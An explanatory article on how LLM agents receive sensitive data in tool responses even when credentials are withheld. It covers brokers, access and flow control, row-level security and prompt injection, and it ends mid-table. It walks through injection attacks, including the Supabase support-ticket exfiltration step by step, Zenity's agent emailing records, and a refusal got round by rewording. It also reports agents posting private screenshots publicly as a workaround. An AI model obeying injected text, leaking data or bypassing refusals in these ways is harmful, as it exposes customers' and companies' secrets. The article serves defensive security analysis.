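# Sensitive data in the responses LLM agents receive, and why withholding the password does not keep it out

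## How sensitive data reaches an agent that has no password

An LLM agent is a large language model that software runs in a loop. The model outputs a request for an action, such as a database query or a web request. The software performs the action and returns the result to the model, which then outputs the next step. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code and search internal records. Much of this work happens in systems that require a login, so the software needs credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that prove a right to use a system. Including a credential in the model's input is risky because the model can repeat any text it receives, and most keys work for whoever holds them. Developers are usually advised to keep credentials out of the model's input, and ordinary engineering can do that quite reliably.

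Withholding a database password from an agent does not stop the agent from receiving the data that the password protects. The database still sends its answers to the agent, and they can contain home addresses, salaries or somebody else's password. Response-data exposure is the presence of such data in the text an agent works from, whether or not the agent holds the credential that protects the source.

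### The agent loop

Suppose a customer asks an online shop's support agent when the shop paid her refund. Her question starts a standard cycle, which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes for developers in *How tool use works*.

The shop's application sends the model the customer's message and a list of tools with the arguments each tool accepts. One of the tools looks up a customer's record. The model cannot run it and can only write a structured request with the tool's name and the customer's number. The application reads the request, logs in to the database with the password from its own configuration, and runs the query. It then sends the model the original messages, the model's tool call and the row the query returned. The application repeats these steps until the model writes an answer instead of another tool call.

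In this arrangement, according to Anthropic, the model receives only a tool's description and result, never its implementation. The password is part of the implementation, so the model never receives it, but it does receive the customer's row, which is the result.

A model's context is all the text it receives in one call: instructions, conversation and earlier tool results. The model keeps nothing between calls, so each call has to supply the whole context again. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Michael Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex appends the output of every tool call to the prompt and sends the whole prompt over the network at the next call. If each of *N* calls adds about *c* tokens (the word fragments that models process), Codex sends roughly *cN*(*N*+1)/2 tokens in all, so the traffic grows with the square of the number of calls. A result that arrives after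 call *k* goes out in each of the *N* − *k* later calls. Suppose the shop's agent worked the same way, looked up the row after its first call and made twenty calls in all. To answer a question about a date, it would have sent the customer's phone number to the model nineteen times.

OpenAI offers a way to refer back to an earlier response without resending it. Bolin explains that Codex does not use it, partly because OpenAI would then have to store the conversation, which its contracts with some customers forbid. The row may also remain after the conversation grows too long. At that point Codex compacts the history, replacing it with a shorter list of items meant to preserve what has happened so far. In the current version, that list includes an encrypted item the developer cannot read, so the developer cannot tell from the list whether a particular phone number survived compaction.

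When the shop's own code runs the tool, it receives the row before the model does and could remove sensitive fields. For some tools, such as web search and web fetch, Anthropic runs the code on its own servers and normally passes the output to the model before the application gets any response, so the developer can't remove anything first.

### One date, twelve fields

The shop's lookup tool serves many kinds of question, so it returns the customer's whole record, which has twelve fields.

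| Fields in the row | Number | Use in answering the question |
|---|---|---|
| Date the shop paid the refund | 1 | The answer |
| Name, email address, phone number, postal address, date of birth, last four card digits | 6 | None |
| Customer number, account status, refund amount, refund reason | 4 | None |
| Staff note, containing a live key for the shop's payment service | 1 | None |

The agent needed one field and received twelve. Six of the extra fields are personal data, information that identifies a particular person. The staff note is worse because it contains a payment key, which an employee pasted there some months ago so that a colleague could retry a failed refund. The key is a deployment secret, a credential that a running system depends on, and nobody has revoked it. It is now in the agent's context, even though the shop withheld the database password from the agent.

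The shop followed the usual guidance. In *Want AI Agents That Don't Spill Secrets?*, Andrea Chiarelli of the identity company Auth0 recommends that the model decide what should happen and that ordinary code carry it out, with only that code handling credentials. He is right that an attacker cannot extract from a model what the model never had. But he treats retrieved documents and secrets as separate categories of sensitive material. He wants the application to filter the documents an agent retrieves while running by the user's permissions before the model sees them, and he describes secrets as credentials that developers embed in an agent's configuration. The key in the staff note belongs to both categories, because it is a secret that arrived in a retrieved document. A permissions filter would have let it through, since support staff are allowed to read customer records.

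### Holding the key, reading the data, passing it on

Three questions about the refund row are easy to confuse: who holds the credential, who may read the data, and where the data may go after someone reads it.

The application holds the credential. A company can move it further from the agent, into a credential broker, a separate service that adds the credential to the agent's calls. Moving it doesn't change the response the agent receives. In the request that ZenML's *Credential Proxy* traces from start to finish, the process running the agent never sees the token but still reads the response body.

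The database's permissions determine who may read the row, and they worked correctly here, since the support agent has a legitimate reason to open customer records. WorkOS's *Keeping credentials out of an AI agent's context with Relay* (2026), which describes a broker that WorkOS sells, treats the scope of an agent's access and the location of its credential as separate problems that need different controls.

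The shop's systems have no rule for where the row may go next, such as whether the agent may put a customer's phone number into a web search or copy a staff note into an email to a courier.

Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of the field, make a similar distinction. Authentication establishes who is acting, action policies limit what that party may do, and information-flow policies govern how data may be used and released after access. Their example is an assistant that prepares a report from approved records, sends it out for review and delivers it to a named recipient. The assistant needs separate permissions to read the records, pass them to an outside service for processing, share the draft with a reviewing agent and deliver the result, and none of these permissions implies the next. They also show how a restriction can be lost between systems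 that each work correctly. For example, a user allows the assistant to send one summary to Alice, but the system turns that into a credential with a general permission to send mail. The mail service finds the credential valid and would deliver any message to any recipient.

Access control governs who may open a record, and information-flow control governs where the data may go after that. *SPA* (2026), a paper on agents that keep working across many queries, summarizes the classical form, in which every value has a security class and information may move only where the ordering of the classes permits. For secrecy, a value *x* may flow to a destination *d* only if class(*x*) ≤ class(*d*). If the customer's row has the class "support staff" and a web search engine has the lower class "public", an agent may copy the row into an internal support ticket but may not send it to the search engine.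 A companion rule for trustworthiness runs in the opposite direction, so unreliable input should not steer an action that requires reliable input. Some newer systems apply these rules to agents by attaching labels to whatever a tool returns.

Zhou and Zhang point out that revoking access to a source blocks future reads but does not affect what a workflow has already stored, and that nobody can recall information from a recipient who already has it. If the shop cut off the support agent's database access one second after the query, the agent would still have all twelve fields.

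### What a fixed program does with the same row

Software has been reading customer tables for decades, and a refund page on the shop's website might run the same query. But the programmer who built that page decided in advance what would happen to the result. The code formats the refund date, puts it in a sentence and sends the sentence to the browser. The other eleven fields stay in the program's memory until the program discards them. A reviewer can read the code before it runs and list every place each field will go. The wording of the staff note doesn't change where the fields go, because the code never acts on the note's text.

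Ordinary programs do leak. A careless error handler may write the whole row to a log file, but the fault is then in a particular line of code, which a programmer can find and change.

An agent has no such line. Zhou and Zhang explain that conventional software fixes its sequence of actions in code, separate from untrusted data, whereas an agent works out its sequence while running, from text that mixes instructions with retrieved material. The model reads the entire row, including the staff note, and generates its next action from all of it. Chiarelli adds that the model processes all the tokens in its context alike and cannot mark some of them as sensitive. If the customer now asks the agent to tell the courier about a change of plan, the model writes an email, and which of the twelve fields it includes may vary each time.

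A decent model asked for a refund date will usually give just the date. Developers often add an instruction never to reveal personal data or keys, which presumably helps, but a model follows instructions only with some probability. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lists relying on a model to censor itself as a common mistake in its security guidance for agents, because models do output personal data and credentials, especially when these entered the context from tool results. SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say* (2025), a report from the Black Hat security conference, describes a researcher at the security firm Zenity who asked a coding agent to find the keys in a code repository. It refused, but when she asked again without calling them keys, it complied. Models have improved since August 2025, and this particular trick may well fail on current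 ones, but the protection still depends on the model following the instruction.

### Where the row can go next

Unless the shop runs a model on its own machines, the company that runs the model gets the row first. The agent sends it in the next request, before the model acts on the data. No instruction to the model can prevent this, because the row has already arrived by the time the model processes the instruction. Lens' *Privacy & PII Controls*, the documentation of a product that sits between agents and models, describes the same path from company system to agent to model provider.

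Logs come close behind, because developers record what goes into and out of their agents for debugging, and the row is recorded too. Grafana's *PII and secrets redaction*, the documentation of a monitoring product, describes one layer of filtering that keeps secrets out of exported traces and a second that catches sensitive data on its way to the model. Companies would hardly need the first layer if traces never contained secrets. The people who read these logs are often engineers who aren't allowed to open the customer table, so a copy in a log can show them customer data without anyone breaking the database's permissions.

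The remaining routes depend on what the model writes. It may include surplus fields in its reply to the customer, which is the one place people tend to check. It may also copy them into the arguments of another tool, such as a search query, a calendar entry or the email to the courier. A tool or channel through which data leaves the agent is called a sink. Many tools are sinks without looking like it. Even a request to load an image can carry data in the image's web address. The model may also save the surplus fields to memory, the notes an agent keeps for later sessions, and they can then resurface in a conversation with somebody else.

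An agent may also pass sensitive data to another agent. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measures this with a benchmark of systems in which a coordinating agent assigns work to others. Messages between the agents leaked sensitive data at a rate of 68.8%, against 27.2% for final outputs, and the paper calculates that an audit of final outputs alone would miss 41.7% of the violations. The benchmark covers only one kind of team structure, so these rates don't show how often a deployed support system leaks. The gap between the two channels is more useful, because it shows that a company that inspects only what its customers see is checking the channel that leaks less. AWS lists filtering replies to users but not messages to other agents as another common mistake.

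### Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta

Suppose now that the message about the refund comes from a fraudster and includes a sentence telling the model to send the record to another address. This is prompt injection, in which text the model reads makes it follow someone else's instructions. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs a user's input as a command. He distinguishes it from jailbreaking, where users get a model to say something it should not. Developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss prompt injection as an embarrassment for the model's maker, even though they bear the loss themselves.

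The attack works because a model receives everything as one sequence of tokens and cannot reliably separate instructions by source. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identifies three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data this way: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. His example of a tool that combines all three is GitHub's official connector for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to tools. An agent using this connector could read public issues that anyone can file, read private code, and publish changes that exposed the private code.

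Researchers have done this to an agent much like the shop's. SC Media reports that Zenity used Microsoft's Copilot Studio to build a test agent for customer service, modelled on one that the consultancy McKinsey used, and that Tamir Ishay Sharbat then sent it a series of emails. The agent emailed back records from the customer database without anyone at the company taking any action. Microsoft blocked the prompts he had used, but Zenity's co-founder Michael Bargury doubted that the fix would stop the same instructions if they were reworded. At the same conference, Rich Harang of Nvidia offered a rule for designers: "if the LLM can see it, the attacker can use it." By that rule, an attacker could use the twelve fields and working payment key in the refund row.

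Willison is scornful of products that claim to detect 95% of injections, which he regards as a failing grade in web security. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in fourteen tries. He advises against combining private data, untrusted content and a channel for sending data out. A support agent can't easily follow that advice, because it needs private data to do its job and has to read customers' messages, which are untrusted. The shop can close some of the outward channels, but the agent's reply to the customer is also one.

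### Leaks with no attacker

The trifecta describes theft, but data also leaks when an agent is trying to finish its work, and this requires no untrusted content. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents inadvertently leak 13,000+ internal screenshots from 300 organizations* traces one such leak to a missing feature. Developers like to attach screenshots to a proposed code change so that colleagues can see the effect. People can do this through GitHub's website, but agents use its command-line tool, which could not attach images in private repositories. So the agents put the images in public repositories and linked to them from the private one. According to the security firm Glow, which found the leak, the screenshots showed unreleased software, client information and financial data. In 93% of cases the images were in repositories under the developer's own username, outside the company's account. At one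 organisation, agents had written the workaround into a skill, a reusable set of instructions, and many of them then applied it to every ticket.

The agents in that case were allowed to see the screens, and the developers' accounts were allowed to create public repositories. A stricter login or a better-hidden key would not have helped, because the missing safeguard was a rule against posting pictures of private software publicly.

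### How many agents reach data nobody approved

There is little data on how common this is, and the most prominent recent figures come from 1Password, which has a commercial interest in the subject. *1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance* (Atwell, 2026) reports an online survey, conducted between 26 May and 3 June 2026, of 1,000 full-time employees at American firms with at least 250 staff. Half worked in IT and security and half in software development. Of the respondents, 71% said that agents had access to sensitive data such as customer information and personnel records. At 41% of organisations, agents were accessing data that nobody had approved for them. Among developers, 47% agreed that one of their agents had taken an unintended action after following instructions embedded in a web page, document, email or tool output.

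1Password sells password management and access control, so it has a commercial interest in these findings. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* notes that the company is building a credential broker, and SecurityBrief US included some of the same survey's figures in its report on the launch of a 1Password access product. The figures are still usable, but they are respondents' estimates. In the same survey, 71% reported gaps in their view of which agents use which credentials, and Atwell concedes that nobody can offer more than a best guess about what agents reach. Her claim that agents access roughly twice as much as they are approved to needs particular care, because it rests on a chart comparing the types of data respondents said agents may access with the types they said agents can access in practice. Nobody measured the volume of data.

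The survey is also about permission to read. Its respondents wanted a central view of access (52%), a complete audit trail (51%) and credentials that expire after each task (47%), all of which would help with agents that access the wrong system. The shop's support agent would not count towards the 41%, because the shop approved its access to the customer table, and the row it received contained the payment key.

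## A credential broker: what it protects and what it lets through

Several companies have built credential brokers, services that add keys to an agent's calls. *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained*, by Infisical, which makes one, lists Anthropic, Vercel, Cloudflare and LangChain as other firms with similar designs. *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) specifies a broker in enough detail that a reader can trace the service's response as well as the key.

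Kenneth Hartman teaches at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. He published the specification on 29 March 2026 as an Internet-Draft, a proposal that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. In late August the IETF's tracker listed only the first version of Hartman's draft and no working group for it. That version expired on 30 September, and Hartman does not appear to have published another. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (Sweeney, 2026) is a draft on a related topic that expires in January 2027.

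### The request, the credential and the response

Hartman's motivating example is an attack on LiteLLM, a gateway that holds many keys because thousands of companies use it to reach AI providers. In March 2026, attackers planted a credential stealer in LiteLLM, and by one estimate the theft affected about 500,000 corporate identities.

Under his design, an agent that needs a service sends the broker a signed form, for example one requesting permission to post to a single Slack channel for sixty seconds. The part of the broker that decides on requests never touches a key, and the part that handles keys acts only on signed decisions, so an attacker who takes over one part does not gain the powers of the other. The broker approves routine requests automatically, refers riskier ones to a person, and requires multi-factor authentication from that person before anything destructive. The form also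 has a field for the agent to explain why it needs access, but the broker must ignore it when deciding, because a compromised agent could write whatever sounded persuasive.

All of this describes the call, and the form has no field for what data the service may return or where the agent may send it.

Hartman defines three ways for the broker to handle an approved call. In the proxy model, the agent sends its request to the broker, which attaches the real key, forwards the request and passes the answer back to the agent. In the token model, the broker uses the long-lived key to obtain a temporary token with narrow permissions and gives it to the agent, which then calls the service itself and receives the answer directly. Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds and GitHub all issue such tokens. The third model, credential wrapping, is for services that accept only long-lived keys. The broker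 gives the agent the real key and schedules its revocation, but the key keeps working if the revocation fails.

| | Proxy (Model A) | Short-lived token (Model B) | Wrapped credential (Model C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent holds | A session token for the broker | A real token, valid for seconds or minutes | The real key, until revocation |
| Path of the request | Agent, broker, service | Agent, service | Agent, service |
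| Path of the response | Service, broker, agent | Service, agent | Service, agent |
| Hartman's advice | Fallback | Primary choice | Old services only |

Whichever model the shop used, its support agent would receive the whole refund row, including the date of birth and the payment key in the staff note.

The broker can change what the agent receives only in the proxy model. Hartman lists the proxy's ability to inspect, log and filter every request and response as a strength, but his technical design, which covers approvals, expiry and audit logs in detail, has no rule for filtering responses. He lists as a weakness that the proxy must understand the format of every service behind it, and a filter for sensitive fields would need that same knowledge.

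He recommends the token model as the primary one, for sensible reasons. It avoids a second network hop on every call, and no single machine has to carry all the traffic. But it takes the broker off the response path. The broker's log would show that the support agent obtained a sixty-second token for the customer table, but its format doesn't record which rows came back.

The recommendation also fits poorly with the draft's advice on stopping agents from bypassing the broker. Hartman suggests firewall rules that block agents from contacting brokered services directly. In the token model, agents are supposed to contact services directly, so a company would need a different checkpoint. He mentions one, a small intermediary that checks tokens on outgoing traffic. It could in principle inspect incoming responses too, but he proposes it only for checking tokens.

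Posta, in *Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents*, thinks Hartman has the order backward and that most companies should start with the proxy. In Hartman's token model, the agent signs a proof with each call that it holds a private key matching the token, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. This safeguard works only if the service checks the proof, and Posta points out that there is no such check for GitHub's personal access tokens, ordinary API keys or most business software. Without the check, anyone who copies the token can use it. Posta builds a proxy gateway, so he has an interest in recommending one, but he's right about how the safeguard fails. His reasons all concern the credential. If companies follow his advice, they will also have a proxy that responses pass through, although somebody still has to program it to examine them.

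### Eleven threats

The draft's abstract promises ten threats and its appendix describes eleven. The last, an agent going around the broker, is presumably a late addition.

| What goes wrong | Threats in the appendix |
|---|---|
| Somebody obtains or keeps a credential | Compromise of the broker; theft and replay of a token; revocation that spreads too slowly |
| Somebody corrupts an approval | Bypassing or tiring out approvers; misleading justifications; malicious input to the policy engine; impersonating an approver; workarounds under pressure |
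| Somebody tampers with the record | Compromise of the audit log |
| Somebody escapes the broker's limits | Calling services around the broker; combining several agents' narrow credentials |

None of the eleven covers the shop's situation, in which the right agent makes an approved request with a valid token and receives more than it should. The closest is the combination of several agents' credentials. Hartman proposes monitoring agents together, because patterns that look harmless individually may add up to data theft. His monitor would track who accessed what, so it would not flag a support agent opening a customer record.

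The omission is defensible because a specification for handling credentials doesn't have to cover data. But the payment key in the staff note is also a credential, and the broker can't make it expire because the vault never held it.

### Corvic's test of its own vault

There is some evidence that brokers protect keys as intended. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested a proxy-type product made by their employer, Corvic AI. On 27 September 2026 they ran two experiments in the product's sandbox, the closed environment where it executes an agent's code. One experiment had access to GitHub and the other to FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's economic data service.

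Each probe was a small check with its expected result written down beforehand. One searched the sandbox's 20 environment variables for anything that looked like a key, and another looked in twelve places where programs usually store credentials. Others tried to reach the internal addresses where cloud machines get their own credentials, and those attempts timed out after six seconds. The code also prepared a GitHub request and inspected it before sending it. None of these probes found a key.

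That last probe shows little on its own, because the vault attaches the key after the request has left the code. A badly designed vault could attach the key to every outgoing request, including one to an attacker's website, and this would not be visible from the code. So the researchers sent requests to echo services, public websites that send back a copy of whatever they receive, and found no key in the copies. They also called OpenAI's interface with the GitHub connection active, and OpenAI rejected the call for lack of authentication. These results could also have meant that the vault attached no keys at all, so the researchers made a real call to GitHub, which succeeded and returned the account's identity.

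All 16 probes, covering seven kinds of control, gave the expected result, but one of the two connections did not work. FRED refused the call because the connection was set to send the key in a request header, and FRED expects it as a parameter in the web address. The paper counts this separately as a configuration error. The failure also weakens the FRED half of the experiment, since an echo without the key would look the same if the vault had never attached a key to any request. The GitHub half is better evidence because it includes a working call for comparison. Kenney and colleagues describe the sample as small and purposive, and they did not test redirects or a compromised destination.

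The probes searched the echo services' replies for credentials, but none checked a response for other sensitive data. The GitHub call was the only probe that fetched protected data, and it passed because the data arrived.

Kenney and colleagues also rated eight threats before and after adding the vault, scoring likelihood and impact from one to five and multiplying the two. The ratings are their judgement of their own product, and they call the ratings directional.

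| Threat | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 | 84% |
| Sending a credential to the wrong destination | 20 | 4 | 80% |
| Finding a credential in the running environment | 20 | 4 | 80% |
| Replay of a long-lived token | 20 | 8 | 60% |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 | 52% |
| Leaks through logs or error messages | 16 | 8 | 50% |
| Misconfigured connection | 9 | 6 | 33% |
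| Connection with too many privileges | 20 | 15 | 25% |

They write that the scores for excess privilege and prompt injection fell least. Their figures support this only for excess privilege, since the injection score fell more than the scores for two of the smaller threats. Excess privilege and injection do have the highest remaining scores, and the explanation given for them is sound. A vault doesn't narrow what a valid key permits, and an injection targets the agent's choice of action, which the vault doesn't control.

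Sensitive data in an authorised answer is not among the eight. Kenney and colleagues address it later, in their deployment advice. They recommend a list of permitted destinations, so that tool output can't move credentials "or sensitive results" elsewhere, and human approval for bulk exports. Both measures are right, but the vault doesn't provide either of them by holding the key.

### A stolen key and a leaked answer

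The best argument for brokers is that a stolen key is usually a far worse loss than a leaked answer. A thief with the shop's database password could read every customer's record from his own computer, return a month later for the new customers, and perhaps change records, until somebody noticed and replaced the password. That can take a long time. Kenney and colleagues cite a 2019 study of public GitHub repositories that found many exposed secrets still worked long after publication. If the agent instead leaks one refund row, the thief gets one customer's details as they stood that day.

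Brokers also prevent a lot of careless key storage. In *Caging the Agents*, Maiti (2026) audited nine agents at a healthcare technology company and found twelve keys in one agent's shell settings. Another file contained every credential its agent had, and any process on the machine could read it. With a broker, the company has one place to store keys and one place to revoke them. Unlike an instruction in a prompt, a broker still protects the keys when the model misbehaves. But a broker is also a very attractive target for attackers. Posta admits that his design creates a database with every user's GitHub and Slack tokens in it, and Hartman rates the compromise of a broker as his one critical threat.

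A leaked answer exposes only what the agent queried, but that can be the whole table. And unlike a password, which the shop can replace in minutes, a customer's date of birth cannot be replaced.

The comparison fails for the staff note, because it contains a working payment key. Anyone who obtains the refund row can use that key from anywhere for as long as it stays valid, and the broker in front of the customer database cannot revoke it.

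### Is there nothing to exfiltrate?

Infisical's *Credential Brokering 101* claims that an agent behind a broker never sees the credential, so if an attacker prompt-injects the agent, "there is nothing to exfiltrate".

The claim is true of the key. But Infisical also traces a request to GitHub, and the trace ends with GitHub's response reaching the agent's machine. The company's other article ends the same trace with the words "The agent gets its data. It never saw the credential." An attacker who wants the contents of a private repository doesn't need the token once the agent has fetched them. Other vendors are more careful. *Data Handling*, part of the documentation for the database query broker OneQuery, warns that agents can still see whatever an approved query returns, and OneQuery's *Threat Model* lists sensitive data in a legitimate result among the remaining problems.

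In Maiti's healthcare design, a separate proxy container runs beside each agent and holds its keys. The agent sends each request to the proxy, which adds the key, forwards the request and returns the response. According to Maiti, someone who compromises the agent gets access to the proxy's interface but not the raw credentials. The interface limits the rate, destination and size of requests. Within those limits, the attacker can still call the services the agent calls and read the responses.

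His next layer lets each agent contact only a short list of outside addresses, so an injected instruction to send query results to an attacker's server fails. But the list for research and development agents includes GitHub, which hosts both the company's private code and everyone else's public repositories. The agents that posted internal screenshots in public repositories were also using GitHub, and a rule that permits the address would have permitted those uploads.

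Maiti also warns that an agent with database access could return unrestricted patient data unless the company adds row-level security, column restrictions and query auditing. None of his four layers restricts rows or columns. He reports on ninety days of operation, but the container that holds the keys belongs to the architecture the company was still migrating to. The measured improvements came from tightening the older machines, so they aren't evidence of how the proxy performs.

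### The confused deputy

An injected agent behind a broker is a recent case of a problem that operating systems had in the 1970s. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The compiler recorded usage in a billing file, so the system allowed it to write there. It also let customers name a file for debugging output. In the attack described in lecture notes from UT Austin, a customer who had no access to the billing file named it as the debugging file, and the compiler overwrote the bills. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write to that file.

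The compiler had its own authority as well as authority from the customer, and it used its own on the customer's behalf, without anyone stealing a credential. This made it a confused deputy, a trusted program that someone with less authority leads into misusing its own.

Users can confuse their own agents. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an agent with access to the personnel database for everyone's salaries. The attack occurs when the agent is permitted to access the database but the user is not. Strangers can also confuse agents. *Silent Egress* (2026) examines web pages whose hidden instructions direct an agent to send data out. Here the user may be entitled to the data, but the agent mistakes the page's instructions for the user's. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) distinguishes this from token theft: "The agent is authorized;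 the use is not intended."

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) uses the same idea in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, which calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". The NCSC's David C, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, concludes that designers should reduce the impact of an attack, and that language models may be a poor fit for systems that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

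Hartman accepts this diagnosis and proposes a credential broker. In *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*, his example agent reads performance metrics, queries a database, opens a ticket and notifies a team on Slack. Without a broker, the agent holds four long-lived keys at once. With one, an attacker who hijacks it through prompt injection while it reads the metrics finds only a read-only token that expires in under a minute. The attacker can't go on to the database because the broker hasn't issued a token for it yet.

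The argument is good against an attacker who takes the token and leaves, but weaker against one who stays and directs the agent, because the agent can request the database token in the usual way. The broker checks the agent's identity, permitted scope and normal behaviour, and a database query is part of this agent's normal work. Hartman's draft includes a monitor for requests that don't match the agent's task, which would catch a metrics agent requesting payroll data. It would not catch a fraudster who gets a refund agent to look up a refund, because that request matches the agent's task. The token's sixty-second lifetime is also long enough for a query, and the answer stays in the context after the token expires.

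*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines three common toolkits for building agents: LangChain with LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's kit for payments. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but by default none checks whether a particular call, with its particular values, is allowed. In a demonstration with a simulated payment system, a compromised model proposed changing a merchant's payout account to the attacker's, and LangChain carried out the change. Mellafe Zuvic's own tool, ScopeGate, compared the account with a list the operator had written and refused. It also blocked all 48 prepared attempts to bypass it, and all 29 unauthorised calls by an attacker model that was told why each call was refused. Those results come from the tool's author and cover a limited set of attacks, though the principle of checking each call's values doesn't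 depend on them. The model must not be able to write to the source of the list, or the injection that corrupts the call could corrupt the list too.

ScopeGate checks a call before it runs. It would stop a refund to the wrong account, but it allows a lookup of the right customer, and the result includes all twelve fields.

### Asking the database for less

Least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the access its task requires, can apply to the data a query returns as well as to the services an agent may call. It has to apply to that data if the agent writes its own queries. A technical brief for Oracle's database security product describes this practice as a new risk (Oracle, 2026).

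How much a broker can help depends on the service, because a token can be only as narrow as the service allows. Hartman's scopes range from reading and writing anywhere in Slack to writing in one channel. For databases, developers often begin with a read-only account. Agno's *Safe data access*, documentation for an agent framework, notes that the read-only setting in its example is only a session default and that the account's permissions are the real boundary. Even a properly read-only account only protects the data from changes. It doesn't keep the data confidential, because the agent can still read it.

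Row-level security goes further by having the database add a condition to every query, such as requiring the row's customer number to match that of the logged-in customer. A query for the whole table then returns only that customer's row. The number must come from the login, because one supplied by the model could come from an injected message. Ayende's *AI Agents Security* treats this as a change of outlook, in which the agent acts for the user and has only the user's rights. This solves the problem in the salary example, because the employee's agent can no longer open the personnel database.

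Columns can be restricted too. OneQuery advises selecting only the columns a task needs, limiting the number of rows and the period they cover, and preferring totals to raw records. Suppose the shop has 40,000 customers with one row each.

| Access for the refund question | Values the agent could read |
|---|---|
| Read-only access to the whole table | 480,000 |
| The logged-in customer's row | 12 |
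| The refund date in that row | 1 |

Only the last line would have kept the payment key out of the agent's context. It takes work to set up, because somebody must decide which columns each kind of question needs, and a question about why the refund was late may well need the staff note. An agent that serves the shop's employees can't use the row rule in this form, because employees help every customer.

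Limits on single queries leave another gap, because an agent that may open any one record at a time can open all of them in turn without exceeding its permission. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and named aggregation bounds, which limit what permitted calls may add up to, as one of the two main problems still open. They also recommend keeping two records for every agent, one of who passed authority to whom and the other of where each piece of content came from and where it can flow. A broker maintains the record of authority. A customer database appears in both records, because the agent needs permission to open it and then carries its contents elsewhere.

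Some systems avoid the difficulty by never giving the model the data. Lightdash, a tool for business charts, has a mode in which the agent can see field names and write queries, but the query tools return only row counts. Lightdash runs the charts itself and shows the results to the user. The model can still make up a figure, and Lightdash's *Data access* advises trusting the chart over the text. The shop could handle refund dates similarly. The agent would choose a standard reply, and ordinary code would look up the date and insert it. The agent would receive no customer data, but it could answer only questions for which somebody had written a reply.

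## A support ticket and a database: the Supabase demonstration

Many developers give an agent far more freedom than Lightdash does, letting the model write its own queries and read whatever comes back. In April 2025 Supabase, which hosts databases for application developers, released an MCP server, a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol. One of the server's tools runs any SQL the model writes. In mid-2025 the security firm General Analysis showed how a stranger could use that tool to steal secrets by filing a support ticket.

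The Supabase case was a demonstration for which General Analysis set up the database, the tickets and the victim. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP security, calls it an incident and retells it as if it had happened to a real developer. In its formal reply that September, *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), Supabase said that no customer had reported a leak through MCP.

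### From the ticket to the tokens and back

Willison (2025) quotes General Analysis's account of the attack. The target is a customer support application that stores tickets in one table and their messages in another. The same database has a private table named for integration tokens, the keys that let an application use other services.

Any customer who can file a ticket can put text into the support tables. The attacker files one containing instructions for a coding assistant to fetch the contents of the token table and post them on the same ticket. So far the attacker has only an ordinary customer login and can't reach the developer's setup, which holds the database credential.

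Later a developer opens Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and asks it to list the latest tickets. The model writes a query, Cursor passes it to the MCP server, and the server runs it with the credential. The tickets, including the attacker's passage, enter the agent's context.

The model treats that passage as an instruction and writes a second query, for the token table. The server runs it with the same credential and returns the tokens. The model then writes a third query, which inserts the tokens into the messages table as a new message on the attacker's ticket, and the server runs that too. The attacker opens the ticket in the application and reads the tokens, which requires only the attacker's own login because customers may read the replies to their own tickets.

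The model never needed the database credential. MCP Directory's developer guide, *Supabase MCP Server*, describes the usual setup, in which the developer stores a Supabase access token in the editor's configuration and the server reads it from there. The model sends SQL and receives rows. Cursor works with files, so it could perhaps have opened the configuration, but the attack didn't depend on that. A credential broker would have attached the key to all three queries, since each came from an authorised developer's agent.

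Supabase now hosts the server itself, and developers normally log in through a browser instead of pasting a token into a file. This moves the credential further from the agent, but Supabase's documentation for the hosted version still warns of an attack with the same steps, from the customer's ticket to the reply that exposes the data.

### Row-level security and the role that skips it

Supabase runs on PostgreSQL, a database system that supports row-level security. Developers write a policy for each table that determines which rows a user can access. A policy on the messages table might limit users to messages from their own tickets, which would prevent the attacker from reading other customers' messages. A sensible policy on the token table would show customers no rows.

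Supabase also provides a role called service_role for trusted server code that has to work across all customers. PostgreSQL does not apply the policies to this role, so its queries can access every row of a table. According to General Analysis, Cursor's connection ran as service_role, so it bypassed row-level security.

Supabase objects to the word "bypass". It says the policies "remain fully enforced", but adds that an MCP server may operate with higher privileges, as this one did. The two companies are describing the same configuration, in which the policies still applied to every role they covered, but the connection used a role they didn't cover.

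Row-level security also has a more general weakness. It checks the user who runs the query, which here was the developer's connection, and cannot check the attacker who wrote the instruction. Even if the connection had used a role that the policies covered, the query would still have returned the tokens if that role was allowed to read the token table. Supabase concedes this later in its reply, where it warns that an agent following an embedded command may expose sensitive data even though row-level security still applies.

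General Analysis wrote in its headline that the server could leak "your entire SQL database". The demonstration leaked one table, but service_role could also have read the others, and an attacker could have requested them in a longer ticket.

### Which single change would have broken the chain

Several changes would have kept the tokens off the ticket, but some of them would still have let the tokens reach the agent, and therefore the company that runs the model.

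| Change | Tokens reach the agent's context | Attacker sees them on the ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the credential from the model | Yes | Yes |
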